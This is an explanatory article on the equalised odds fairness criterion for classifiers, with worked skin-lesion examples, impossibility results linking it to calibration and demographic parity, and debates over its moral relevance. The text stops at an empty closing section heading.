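# Equalised odds: its definition, its trade-off with accuracy, and how image classification benchmarks report it

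## What equalised odds requires of a classifier

Equalised odds is a fairness criterion for classifiers, the programs that sort cases into categories. It requires that people with the same true label get the same pattern of predictions whichever group they belong to, for instance women or men, or patients with lighter or darker skin. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced the criterion under the name "equalized odds" in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* and tested it on credit scores. Their definition applies to any form of input, such as a row of financial data or a photograph. Image models have since become a separate field of fairness testing. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) presents NH-Fair, a benchmark (a shared test set-up) for comparing methods that aim to make such models fairer.

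### Counting errors group by group

A hypothetical classifier labels photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign. The task is binary because there are two possible labels, and by convention the label of interest, here "malignant", is called positive. The test set has 2,000 photographs with reliable diagnoses, 1,000 from patients with lighter skin (group A) and 1,000 from patients with darker skin (group B). Skin type is the protected attribute, the characteristic that divides people for the comparison. In group A, 500 lesions are malignant, and in group B, 200 are. A group's base rate is the share of its cases that are truly positive, so the base rates are 0.50 for group A and 0.20 for group B.

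A confusion matrix is a table of counts for the four combinations of true and predicted label. A malignant lesion is a true positive if the classifier calls it malignant and a false negative if the classifier calls it benign. A benign lesion is a false positive if the classifier calls it malignant and a true negative if the classifier calls it benign.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truly positive images | 500 | 200 |
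| True positives | 450 | 156 |
| False negatives | 50 | 44 |
| Truly negative images | 500 | 800 |
| False positives | 50 | 112 |
| True negatives | 450 | 688 |
| True positive rate (TPR) | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Share of positive predictions | 0.500 | 0.268 |
| Accuracy | 0.900 | 0.844 |

The rates differ in what they divide by. The TPR divides the true positives by all truly positive images (450 out of 500 in group A, 156 out of 200 in group B), and the FPR divides the false positives by all truly negative images. The PPV divides the true positives by all images that the classifier calls malignant (156 out of 268 in group B). *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) has a table of other names for several of these quantities. The TPR is also called sensitivity or recall,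 the PPV is called precision, and the base rate is called prevalence.

The classifier's accuracy over all 2,000 images is 0.872, but this figure doesn't show how its errors differ between the groups. It misses 22% of malignant lesions in group B, compared with 10% in group A. It also gives false alarms for a larger share of harmless lesions in group B. Equalised odds requires both error rates to be equal across the groups, so the classifier fails on both. Comparing raw counts would be misleading, because the classifier misses fewer cancers in group B (44 against 50) only because group B has fewer cancers.

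*Fairness Metrics* (Garg, Villasenor and Foggo, 2020) describes a loan model that violates equalised odds in a different way. In an orange group of 60 people, the model approves 28 of the 40 who would repay and 8 of the 20 who would default. In a blue group of 40, it approves 8 of the 20 who would repay and 4 of the 20 who would default. The orange group therefore has a TPR of 0.7 and an FPR of 0.4, and the blue group has a TPR of 0.4 and an FPR of 0.2. (The paper's text swaps the two FPRs; the values here are calculated from its counts.) This model approves orange applicants at a higher rate, whether or not they would repay, whereas the skin classifier performs worse in group B. Both violate equalised odds, so a reader told only that a classifier violates it cannot tell which problem it has.

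### The definition

Hardt and colleagues state the criterion as a conditional independence. Write Y for the true label, Ŷ for the prediction and G for the group. A classifier satisfies equalised odds if Ŷ and G are independent given Y:

Ŷ ⊥ G | Y

Once the diagnosis is known, the patient's group should give no further information about the classifier's output. Predictions may still correlate with group membership, as long as the true label fully accounts for the correlation. An excellent classifier will label more lesions malignant in group A because more of them are malignant.

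With two labels and two groups, the condition becomes a pair of equations:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and for y = 0

Setting y = 1 gives equal TPRs and setting y = 0 gives equal FPRs. The false negative and true negative rates must then be equal too, since each is one minus one of these rates. The choice of positive label doesn't affect whether a classifier satisfies equalised odds, because making "benign" the positive label would only swap the names of the four rates.

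Equalised odds does not guarantee equal overall accuracy, though some descriptions suggest it does. Hardt and colleagues write that the criterion makes accuracy "equally high in all demographics", which is right within each true label but not for overall accuracy. If both groups had a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.20, equalised odds would hold, but accuracy would be 0.85 in group A and 0.82 in group B. Group B's accuracy would be lower because a larger share of its lesions are benign, and this classifier is less accurate on benign lesions. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, call equalised odds strictly stronger than equal overall accuracy, which is true when the groups have the same base rate but generally false when they do not.

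The conditional-independence form already covers any number of labels and groups. Written out, as Grazioso and colleagues do, it reads:

P(Ŷ = k | Y = j, G = a) = P(Ŷ = k | Y = j, G = b), for all labels j and k and all groups a and b

Equalised odds requires every cell of the confusion matrix, taken as a share of its true class, to match across groups. With K labels, each group has K(K − 1) independent rates, which is 2 for a binary classifier and 42 for one that sorts lesions into seven types. Using several protected attributes can also increase the number of groups. Grazioso and colleagues cross the attributes' values, so six skin types and two sexes make twelve groups.

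*Disparate Conditional Prediction in Multiclass Classifiers* (2022) describes this as the strongest fairness requirement that can be set using only the groups' confusion matrices. *Blackbox Post-Processing for Multiclass Fairness* (2022) presents several weaker versions alongside the full one. The loosest of its error-rate versions compares only the diagonal of the matrix, which is the share of each true class that the model gets right. Suppose a classifier misses 10% of melanomas in both groups, but mistakes them for harmless moles in one group and for another cancer in the other. The diagonals agree, even though the misdiagnosed patients in the first group are sent home while those in the second have surgery. Grazioso and colleagues point to earlier work that presented the diagonal condition as the multi-class form of equalised odds, so a multi-class figure under that name means little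 until its formula is known.

### Equal opportunity and demographic parity

Equal opportunity requires equal TPRs across groups but not equal FPRs. Hardt and colleagues proposed it in the same paper for cases where people with one true label have a claim to a benefit, such as applicants who would repay a loan. Those applicants should have the same chance of getting the loan whichever group they belong to, but the condition does not constrain how the classifier treats applicants who would default. The skin classifier fails this weaker test as well, with TPRs of 0.90 and 0.78. If its TPR in group B rose to 0.90 and nothing else changed, equal opportunity would hold but equalised odds would still fail, because the FPRs would remain at 0.10 and 0.14.

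Makhlouf and colleagues illustrate the difference with an extreme hypothetical example. An employer offers jobs to half of the qualified women and half of the qualified men, which satisfies equal opportunity. The employer also hires 94 of 95 unqualified men and rejects the only unqualified woman. This disparity does not affect equal opportunity, because the TPR does not count false positives. Equal opportunity also considers only one label, so whether a classifier satisfies it can depend on which label is called positive.

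Demographic parity requires the same share of positive predictions in every group, regardless of the true labels. The skin classifier calls 50% of lesions malignant in group A and 26.8% in group B, so it fails. Hardt and colleagues, building on earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and others, object that a decision maker can satisfy this criterion by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, so long as the percentages match. They also object that it rules out the perfect predictor whenever base rates differ. In the lesion data, a classifier that flags 35% of each group must miss at least 150 of the 500 cancers in group A and raise at least 150 false alarms in group B, which has only 200 cancers.

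However, equalised odds can reproduce an imbalance that already exists in the true labels. Makhlouf and colleagues describe 20 male applicants, 16 of them qualified, and 20 female applicants, 2 of them qualified. An employer who hires 8 of the qualified men and 1 of the qualified women meets equalised odds exactly, and the workforce is as lopsided as the pool of qualified candidates. Whether this counts against the criterion depends on whether one accepts the true labels as a fair starting point. Most people would accept a biopsy result, but the case is much less clear for a label such as "qualified", which may itself reflect unequal treatment.

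### Perfect, constant and random classifiers all pass

A perfect classifier has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0 in every group, so it satisfies equalised odds whatever the base rates are. More generally, if Ŷ always equals Y, then group membership cannot affect the prediction once Y is fixed.

A useless classifier can also satisfy equalised odds. One that labels every photograph "benign" has a TPR and FPR of 0 in both groups, and one that labels every photograph "malignant" has a TPR and FPR of 1. One that assigns "malignant" at random with probability p has a TPR and FPR of p in both groups, apart from chance variation in a finite sample. In each case the output does not depend on the image, so it cannot depend on the group once the true label is fixed. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that such trivial solutions always exist, and they define the task as finding a good predictor among those that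 meet the condition.

In the lesion data, the classifier that finds 606 of the 700 cancers fails equalised odds, while the one that finds none of them passes, with an accuracy of 0.65 because 1,300 of the 2,000 lesions are benign. Equalised odds requires error rates to be equal across groups but doesn't limit how high they are, so reporting that a model satisfies it, without any measure of performance, doesn't show that the model has learned anything.

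### From a single cut-off to the whole score

Most image classifiers output a score, usually between 0 and 1, and assign a label by comparing the score with a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more cancers but also raises more false alarms. As the threshold moves, the pair (FPR, TPR) traces the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, and each group has its own. The table above gives the point (0.10, 0.90) on group A's curve and (0.14, 0.78) on group B's.

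Hardt and colleagues extend the definition to a score R, which must be independent of G given Y. This is equivalent to requiring that each threshold put all groups at the same point on their ROC curves, so every classifier made by thresholding R satisfies equalised odds.

A model can satisfy equalised odds at one threshold and violate it at another. Suppose that at a threshold of 0.5 a model has a TPR of 0.85 and an FPR of 0.12 in both groups, so it satisfies equalised odds. At 0.7 the same model might have a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.05 in group A, but 0.55 and 0.03 in group B. A hospital that raised the threshold to 0.7 because its dermatologists were overloaded would then lose equalised odds without retraining the model. In *Towards Threshold Invariant Fair Classification*, Chen and Wu (2020) criticise models that meet a fairness constraint only at their default threshold. They show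 that equalised odds holds at all thresholds if the groups have equal score distributions within each true label. *FROC* (2024) uses the name "Equalized ROC" for a related extension of the criterion to every threshold.

Coinciding ROC curves are not sufficient evidence that a classifier satisfies equalised odds, because the plot does not show which threshold produced which point. Hardt and colleagues distinguish "identical" curves, which agree at every threshold, from "matching" curves, which cover the same points but not necessarily at the same thresholds. In one of their constructions, scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +1 for positives and −1 for negatives. They then raise one group's scores by 1 and lower the other's by 1. The two ROC curves coincide and the areas under them are equal, but a common threshold of zero gives the first group a TPR of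 about 0.98 and an FPR of 0.50, and the second a TPR of 0.50 and an FPR of about 0.02. Separate thresholds for the two groups would fully equalise these rates. Where the curves differ in shape, the repair procedure in the 2016 paper also adds some randomisation to the thresholds.

### Other names and earlier versions

Equalised odds also appears under other names. Grazioso and colleagues treat it as the measure of "separation", the general requirement that prediction and group be independent given the true label. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses "error rate balance" to mean equal false positive and false negative rates at one chosen threshold of a risk score, so a score can have it at one threshold but not at another.

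"Disparate mistreatment" is a looser match for equalised odds. In *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016) use it for any difference between groups in misclassification rates, including the overall error rate and the share of positive predictions that are wrong. Avoiding it is equivalent to equalised odds only when the rates compared are the FPR and the false negative rate together. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) calls a closely related definition "conditional procedure accuracy equality".

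The idea is also older than machine learning. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace it to American debates about whether school and employment tests discriminated by race. Nancy Cole proposed equal true positive rates, now called equal opportunity, in 1973, and Petersen and Novick considered equal true positive and true negative rates together in 1976. By their account, researchers then largely stopped looking for a formal definition of test fairness, partly because there was no guidance on when to prefer one competing definition over another.

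### Why its authors wanted it

Hardt and colleagues wanted a fairness criterion that a perfect predictor would always satisfy, which demographic parity does not guarantee. Under their criterion, better prediction can also mean greater fairness, and a developer can work towards both by collecting features that bear more directly on the true label.

Their other motive is to shift the burden of poor prediction from applicants to the lender. When a model predicts badly for a small group, a lender with no fairness constraint may turn most of that group away, including creditworthy members. Under equalised odds the lender cannot exploit better predictions for the majority, because every group has to sit at the same point in the ROC plane. The best curve the lender can reach is the lowest of the groups' curves at each FPR. Profit therefore depends on the group that the model predicts worst, which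 gives the lender a reason to improve the model for that group.

The paper illustrates this with 301,536 credit scores from 2003 and four racial groups. A lender under equalised odds keeps 80.2% of the maximum profit, against 92.8% under equal opportunity and 69.8% under demographic parity. Borrowers still bear some of the burden, though. According to the paper, lending becomes more conservative under equalised odds, so reliable borrowers in all groups find it slightly harder to get a loan. The incentive also depends on the decision maker losing something when a prediction is wrong. A lender loses money on a bad prediction, but when a skin classifier misses a melanoma, the patient is harmed first, and the hospital or the developer may pay little unless a regulator or a court makes them.

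Checking whether a classifier satisfies equalised odds requires only the true label, the prediction and the group for each example. An auditor can therefore do it without access to the model, which is a large practical advantage. However, Hardt and colleagues construct two situations in which these data have identical statistics. In one, the most accurate score uses group membership or a stand-in for it. In the other, it uses only a feature such as wealth, which determines the chance of repayment and happens to differ between groups. Many people would judge the two situations differently, but no test using only these data can distinguish them. Hardt and colleagues therefore suggest using equalised odds to find possible problems that need further scrutiny, and do not treat a pass as proof of fairness or a failure as proof of unfairness.

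## When to ask for equalised odds, and what it rules out

When two groups have different base rates, a classifier that satisfies equalised odds will usually fail other fairness criteria. Researchers proved this in 2016 and 2017, during an argument about COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS rated Black defendants who did not reoffend as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that high-risk ratings were correct equally often for both races. Both findings were true of the same data, because the base rates differed and equally reliable ratings therefore made unequal error rates unavoidable. Anyone who asks for equalised odds is giving up another fairness criterion and needs a reason for that choice.

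### Equal error rates, unequal predictive values

The positive predictive value (PPV) depends on the base rate as well as on the error rates. If p is a group's base rate, then a share p × TPR of its cases are true positives and a share (1 − p) × FPR are false positives, so:

PPV = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Chouldechova solves this for the FPR:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

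If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV and TPR, their FPRs must differ. By the same formula, if these groups have the same TPR and FPR, their PPVs must differ.

Suppose a developer adjusts the skin lesion classifier so that both groups get the error rates that group B had before, a TPR of 0.78 and an FPR of 0.14. Equalised odds now holds. The 1,000 lesions in each group give these results:

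| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Lesions the classifier calls malignant | 460 | 268 |
| Truly malignant among these | 390 | 156 |
| PPV | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Lesions the classifier calls benign | 540 | 732 |
| Truly malignant among these | 110 | 44 |
| Share of "benign" results that are wrong | 0.20 | 0.06 |

A "malignant" result now means an 85% chance of cancer in group A and a 58% chance in group B. A "benign" result is also much less reliable in group A, where one in five is wrong.

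This is because the odds that a flagged lesion is malignant equal the group's base odds multiplied by TPR/FPR. Equalised odds makes TPR/FPR the same in both groups, here about 5.6. The base odds are 1 to 1 in group A and 1 to 4 in group B, so the odds after a flag also differ by a factor of four, however good the classifier is. To raise group B's PPV to 0.85 at the same TPR, the developer would have to cut its FPR from 0.14 to 0.035, which would again violate equalised odds.

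*Beyond Impossibility* (2022) includes one exception in its analysis. A classifier with no false positives has a PPV of 1 in both groups, even if it misses many cancers. Its "benign" results would still be less reliable in group A unless it also caught every cancer.

In the Florida data that Chouldechova examined, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so the error rates had to differ at any COMPAS cut-off where the PPVs matched.

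### Calibrated scores meet the same problem

Many image models output a probability, which a doctor may prefer to a yes or no. Such scores are usually expected to be calibrated within groups. Among lesions in group A with a score of 0.7, for example, 70% should be malignant, and the same should be true in group B and at every other score. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) combined calibration with two other conditions. "Balance for the positive class" requires truly positive cases to have the same average score in both groups, and "balance for the negative class" requires the same of truly negative cases. Equalised odds for a score is stricter than balance because it requires the whole distributions to match, not just the averages, so a result that rules out balance also rules out equalised odds.

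They proved that all three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the available features allow perfect prediction.

The idea of the proof fits in two lines of algebra. Calibration means that the scores in a group must add up to the number of positive cases in it. The 1,000 scores in group A must therefore sum to 500, and those in group B to 200. Let y be the average score of a malignant lesion and x the average score of a benign one. The balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups, so:

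Group A: 500x + 500y = 500

Group B: 800x + 200y = 200

The first equation gives y = 1 − x and the second gives y = 1 − 4x. Both hold only if x = 0 and y = 1, so every benign lesion scores 0 and every malignant one scores 1. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and would have many solutions. The argument does not depend on the scoring method, and Kleinberg and colleagues point out that it also applies to human judges.

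*The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) shows that, under very general conditions, low prediction error often implies calibration. Standard training minimises average error with no fairness term, so it tends to produce calibrated models even when developers don't ask for calibration. Where base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, this also tends to move models away from equalised odds. An error-rate gap in an ordinary image model is therefore not, by itself, evidence that its developers made a mistake.

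### Demographic parity as well leaves nothing useful

The share of a group that gets a positive prediction is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, which is the same as FPR + p × (TPR − FPR). Under equalised odds the TPR and FPR are common to both groups, so the difference between their positive prediction rates is:

(difference in base rates) × (TPR − FPR)

In the table above, the difference is 0.30 × 0.64 = 0.192, which matches the gap between the shares of 46% and 26.8%. Demographic parity requires this difference to be zero. If the base rates differ, the TPR must then equal the FPR, so the classifier flags harmless lesions as often as malignant ones. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) examines when a classifier that meets equalised odds can also meet demographic parity.

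Chai, Lu and Wang (2026) prove as a lemma in *Rethinking Pareto Frontier* that, when base rates are unequal, the best classifier that satisfies both criteria is exactly as accurate as one that gives everybody the same label. They set the TPR and FPR to a common value t. Accuracy is then a linear function of t, so it peaks at t = 0 or t = 1, where the classifier labels everyone negative or everyone positive. For the lesions, the peak accuracy is 0.65.

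The identity also shows how restrictive it would be to require nearly equal positive prediction rates. If a regulator allowed these rates to differ by up to 0.05, a classifier that met equalised odds on the lesion data could have a TPR at most 0.17 above its FPR, so it would be close to useless. If the base rates differed by only 0.02, the same allowance would not constrain the classifier.

Equal opportunity, the weaker criterion that compares only TPRs, does not have this conflict with demographic parity, as Makhlouf and colleagues note. Satisfying both can still give one group a much higher FPR. Suppose the classifier has a TPR of 0.90 in both groups and flags half of each group. Group A would then have an FPR of 0.10. Group B has only 200 cancers, so 320 of its 500 flagged lesions would be harmless, an FPR of 0.40.

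*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) combines these conflicts in one statement. It covers demographic parity, equalised odds and "sufficiency", which requires a given score to mean the same risk in both groups. If base rates differ, no useful score can meet any two of these criteria unless it is perfect.

Their main theorem goes further and shows that, whenever the groups' data differ at all, a model can pass any finite list of fairness criteria and still violate another. This is a good reason not to treat passing a long checklist as proof of fairness, but the theorem has limited practical force because the violated criterion may have no moral importance. For example, photographs of lighter and darker skin differ in brightness, so a criterion requiring equal average brightness across the groups would be violated without anybody being worse off.

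### How much room the theorems leave

All these results concern exact equality. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version: if the three conditions nearly hold, then either prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. How near depends on the numbers, and the sums from their proof give a rough guide. Suppose balance holds exactly, but calibration is slightly off, so that each group's average score can miss its base rate by up to δ. Then:

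y − x ≥ 1 − 2δ / (difference in base rates)

For the lesion data, with δ = 0.05, the average malignant lesion must score at least 0.67 more than the average benign one. Averages of 0.79 and 0.11 would just meet this requirement, and they describe a good but far from perfect model. If the base rates differed by 0.10, the same tolerance would rule out only scores worse than chance. *Beyond Impossibility* similarly concludes that when base rates differ substantially, a predictor that comes close to both equalised odds and sufficiency must be close to perfectly accurate.

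Some evidence suggests that the looser versions can often be achieved. Chouldechova calculated that if COMPAS kept its PPV for Black defendants at 0.591, the value for white defendants, equalising the FPRs would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants to about 0.7. If the PPVs may differ by 0.05, however, a fairly large range of error rates becomes possible. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes experiments on 18 real-world datasets in which many models were approximately fair on criteria that conflict in theory. How encouraging this is depends on what size of gap counts as small, since a gap of five percentage points in missed cases could be serious for a cancer test.

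Another option is to keep calibration exact and relax equalised odds. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows that a calibrated score can satisfy one error constraint, such as equal average scores for positive cases, but cannot satisfy two different ones unless it predicts perfectly. Their method satisfies the one constraint by withholding information about randomly chosen members of the better-served group when making predictions.

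Suppose a calibrated model gives malignant lesions an average score of 0.85 in group A and 0.68 in group B, and benign lesions an average of 0.15 and 0.08. To lower group A's malignant average to 0.68, the method replaces the scores of about 49% of group A's patients, chosen at random, with the group's base rate of 0.50. The scores stay calibrated because half of those patients have cancer. But the average score of a benign lesion in group A rises to 0.32, four times the average in group B, and nobody in group B benefits. Pleiss and colleagues prove that no other method meets the constraint with fewer errors if the original models cannot be improved. They find the result unsettling, and a hospital seems unlikely to adopt the method.

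Sometimes even this is impossible. A calibrated score for group B cannot average more than 0.20 on benign lesions, the value it would have if every patient got the base rate. If group A's average were 0.25, withholding could not make group B match it. Pleiss and colleagues found this problem with COMPAS. On an income dataset, the method equalised one kind of error between women and men but widened the gap in the other. Only a heart disease dataset, where the two age groups already had similar weighted error rates, needed little change.

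Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, found a more attractive approach. They require the score to be calibrated and the yes-or-no decision based on it to satisfy equalised odds, so no single output has to satisfy both. A calibrated score with a common cut-off c can produce a given decision rule if, in every group, the PPV is at least c and the share of negative results that are wrong is below c. The adjusted lesion classifier meets this test for any cut-off from about 0.21 to 0.58. The score needs only two values per group: 0.85 and 0.20 in group A, and 0.58 and 0.06 in group B. This score is calibrated, and a cut-off of 0.5 gives decisions that satisfy equalised odds.

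Reich and Vijaykumar's method removed the racial gap in COMPAS decisions at a cut-off of 0.54 while keeping the scores calibrated. This is consistent with the failure reported by Pleiss and colleagues, who compared average scores rather than decisions. In a lending example, equalising the true positive rates cost the lender money, but keeping the scores calibrated did not add to the loss.

The approach has two limits that matter for medical images. First, the PPVs remain unequal, so Chouldechova's result still applies to the decisions. Second, the right cut-off depends on how much worse one error is than the other. If a missed melanoma counts as nine times worse than a false alarm, the right cut-off is 0.10, and the adjusted classifier no longer qualifies because lesions it classifies as benign in group A have a 20% chance of being cancer, so a doctor would biopsy them anyway. Equalised odds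 at that cut-off would need a different operating point with far fewer misses. Whether one exists depends on how informative the images are, since more informative data always widens the range of possible solutions.

Base rates can sometimes change. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, model people who decide whether to comply with a rule partly because of how a classifier will treat them. An institution first adds randomness to its decisions to equalise the error rates. It then adjusts the rewards or penalties until both groups comply at the same rate, which makes equal PPVs possible as well. The drawback is that the same decision may carry a larger fine for one group than for the other. This approach might apply to tax audits or benefit rules, but it does not apply to lesions because incentives cannot change whether a lesion is benign.

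### The case for equal error rates

Equalised odds makes most sense when the label is trustworthy and a wrong decision is itself the harm. Hardt and colleagues put reliable target variables first among their recommendations because, under the criterion, only the true label can justify a difference in predictions. If the label records what matters, two patients with melanoma have the same claim to a correct diagnosis, and their skin type should not change their chances of getting one.

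In her 2020 article *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues for looking at errors. Equal predictive accuracy ensures that a score means the same thing for each group, so it concerns what we should believe about a person. Fairness usually concerns how we treat people, and a false positive or false negative is a way of treating someone wrongly. Hellman prefers to compare the ratio of false positives to false negatives, a measure related to equalised odds. She sees unequal ratios as a good reason to suspect unfairness, though not as unfair in themselves.

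Chouldechova derives an exact link between error rates and harm under a simple sentencing policy, in which a high-risk rating brings the maximum penalty and a low-risk rating the minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the groups is the difference in their FPRs multiplied by the gap between the two penalties. The same reasoning applies to diagnosis. The original skin classifier missed 10% of cancers in group A and 22% in group B. If patients with a "benign" result go home untreated, 12 more of every 100 cancer patients go untreated in group B than in group A. This difference is the TPR gap, whatever the PPVs are.

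The connection weakens when a later decision uses the output alongside other information. A dermatologist who sees a risk score together with the patient's history may correct some errors and add others. Calibration matters more for this use, because if a score of 0.3 meant different risks in different groups, the dermatologist would have a reason to read it differently depending on skin type.

### Two situations with the same statistics

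Hardt and colleagues themselves describe two lending situations that no test based only on labels, groups and scores can tell apart. This is one of the main objections to relying on equalised odds.

In the first, one feature, such as the language a person speaks at home, is only a stand-in for group membership. A second feature, such as a record of financial activity, relates to the group only through repayment. The most accurate score adds the two features together, so it raises or lowers people's scores based on their group. The best score under equalised odds uses only the financial record.

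In the second situation, wealth alone determines the chance of repayment and is the most accurate score. The best score that satisfies equalised odds is wealth minus a correction for group membership.

Their formulas, which code the groups as +1 and −1, show how differently the criterion affects individuals. In the second situation, equalised odds introduces a correction by group. Two applicants from different groups who both have a wealth value of 0.5 and a 73% chance of repaying get scores of −0.5 and 1.5. In the first situation, equalised odds removes profiling by group. Two applicants from different groups whose financial record has the value 0.5 both get 0.5, while the most accurate score gives them 1.5 and −0.5.

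This is a strong objection to treating equalised odds as a definition of fairness, but a weaker one to using it as a warning sign, as Hardt and colleagues recommend. It also gives no reason to prefer calibration or demographic parity, since any test that uses only labels, groups and scores has the same limitation. To resolve the question, an investigator needs to know what the features mean and how they cause the outcome. This is harder with image models because pixels do not have names like "wealth", but it helps that an investigator can alter a photograph. If darkening the skin around a lesion changes the score while the lesion stays the same, the model is probably using skin tone itself, as in the first situation.

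### Error rates and the spread of risk

Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel objected in their 2018 paper *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that error rates depend on how risk is distributed within a group as well as on how the decision maker treats people. A decision maker who estimates each person's risk correctly and applies the same threshold to everyone will still produce unequal error rates if one group has more people near the threshold.

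The original skin classifier, with its TPRs of 0.90 and 0.78, could be an example. Suppose that in group A, 500 lesions have a 90% risk of being malignant and 500 have a 10% risk. In group B, 268 have a 58% risk and 732 have a 6% risk. A doctor who knows these risks and flags every lesion above 50% will have the same error rates that violated equalised odds. The scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone. On this view, equalising the error rates would mean treating lesions of equal risk differently.

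The philosopher Brian Hedden makes the same point with a thought experiment in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). People in two rooms each hold a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads, and a predictor reads each person's coin. Nothing about this seems unfair to anyone. Yet if the rooms contain different mixtures of coins, the predictor will violate equal error rates and most of the other well-known statistical criteria. Hedden concludes that, of the criteria he considers, only calibration within groups could be a requirement of fairness. Robert Long's *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2021) argues that equality of false positive rates is morally irrelevant and does not measure fairness. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019) calls separation, the general form of equalised odds, "a fundamentally unhelpful fairness criterion".

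An FPR can even change without any decision changing. If someone added 800 obviously harmless moles to group B's test images and the classifier correctly labelled them all harmless, group B's FPR would fall from 0.14 to 0.07, although every original patient would get the same result.

These arguments show that an error-rate gap does not prove unfair treatment, but they are a weaker reason to ignore the gap. Once we know a coin's bias, no further study would improve our prediction of how it lands. A lesion, however, is already malignant or benign when someone photographs it, so a "58% risk" describes what a particular model could learn from a particular image. A different model might have put the same lesion at 95% or 5%. If group B's risks cluster near the threshold because the developer had few photographs of darker skin, the people in that group are worse off because of somebody's choices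 about data, and the error rates would reveal this even though calibration would not.

Calibration can hide deliberate neglect. The withholding method that Pleiss and colleagues describe ignores the images of half of a group's patients but leaves scores perfectly calibrated. A clinic that did this to group B through indifference would pass a calibration test, and the problem would show in its high rate of missed cancers. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that calibration is not enough to show fairness, and give the example of a lender who discriminates by judging applicants on their neighbourhood and ignoring their individual finances.

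An investigator can also test how far known differences in risk explain a gap. Chouldechova did this for COMPAS defendants who did not reoffend. The odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times higher for Black defendants than for white ones, and still 1.72 times higher after she adjusted for age, sex, number of earlier offences and severity of the charge. Differences in risk that the data did not record could account for some of the remaining gap. For lesions, an investigator could compare error rates among tumours of the same type and size. If a model misses more small, early melanomas in group B than in group A, a difference in the mix of cases is a much less likely explanation.

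### When the labels are biased

Equalised odds measures errors against the recorded labels as if they were true, so mistakes in the labels can hide real differences in treatment. Chouldechova raises this problem for criminal justice, where the data record who was caught rather than who offended. In 2015, American police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If the chance of being caught differs between groups, comparing their error rates may be misleading.

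The same thing can happen with medical images. A biopsy is strong evidence, but only for lesions that a doctor chose to biopsy. Suppose doctors overlooked another 50 cancers in group B and recorded them as benign. The classifier learned from similar records and flags only 10 of them. The recorded TPR in group B is still 0.78, but the real TPR is 166 out of 250, or 0.66. A developer who equalised the recorded rates would report success while the classifier still missed about a third of the cancers in group B.

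The objection is correct, but it also applies to PPV, calibration and plain accuracy, which rely on the same labels, so switching to one of them would not help. Demographic parity avoids the problem by ignoring labels. That could be reasonable if the groups probably have the same true base rate and the recorded difference comes from prejudice, but it would be a poor solution for a disease that really is more common in one group. It is usually better to check the labels, for instance by having specialists re-examine a random sample of the "benign" cases in each group.

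### Skin lesions and attractive faces

The case for equalised odds is fairly strong in skin lesion diagnosis. Whether a lesion is malignant doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the patient, and a laboratory can check it. A missed cancer can kill the patient, and a false alarm means an unnecessary procedure. Better images, or more of them, may also close a gap in error rates between groups.

How the clinic will use the output remains open. If an app tells people whether to see a doctor, its errors reach them directly, so the error rates in each group should come first. The TPR gap matters especially, since a miss is usually worse than a false alarm. If the model gives a specialist a probability, calibration within groups is at least as important as the error rates. The design by Reich and Vijaykumar could provide both, if the cut-off and image quality allow it. In either case, the specialist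 needs to know the PPV for each group, because equalised odds guarantees that it will differ when the disease is more common in one of them. A test set with equal numbers of malignant and benign images in every group would hide this difference until the model reached the clinic.

Chai and colleagues test their methods partly on CelebA, a collection of 202,599 face photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes. They use "attractive" as the label to predict and sex as the protected attribute. A false positive here is a face that the classifier labels attractive but that was recorded as not attractive, and no objective test could show which is right. Equalised odds then requires the classifier to reproduce the recorded judgements, including any prejudice in them, equally faithfully for women and men. If women are recorded as attractive more often than men, a classifier that meets the criterion will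 also label women attractive more often, and the gap will equal the difference in base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR).

Some face attributes are more subjective than others. Two people will nearly always agree on whether someone is wearing glasses, so unequal error rates for that label mean that the model recognises the attribute less accurately in one group. For a more subjective label such as "attractive", researchers can still use an equalised odds figure to check whether a training method equalises error rates against a fixed set of labels, but the figure provides no evidence about whether the people in the photographs are treated fairly. Anyone planning to use such a classifier on real people would first have to explain why its label should count as the truth.

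## Turning the definition into a gap number

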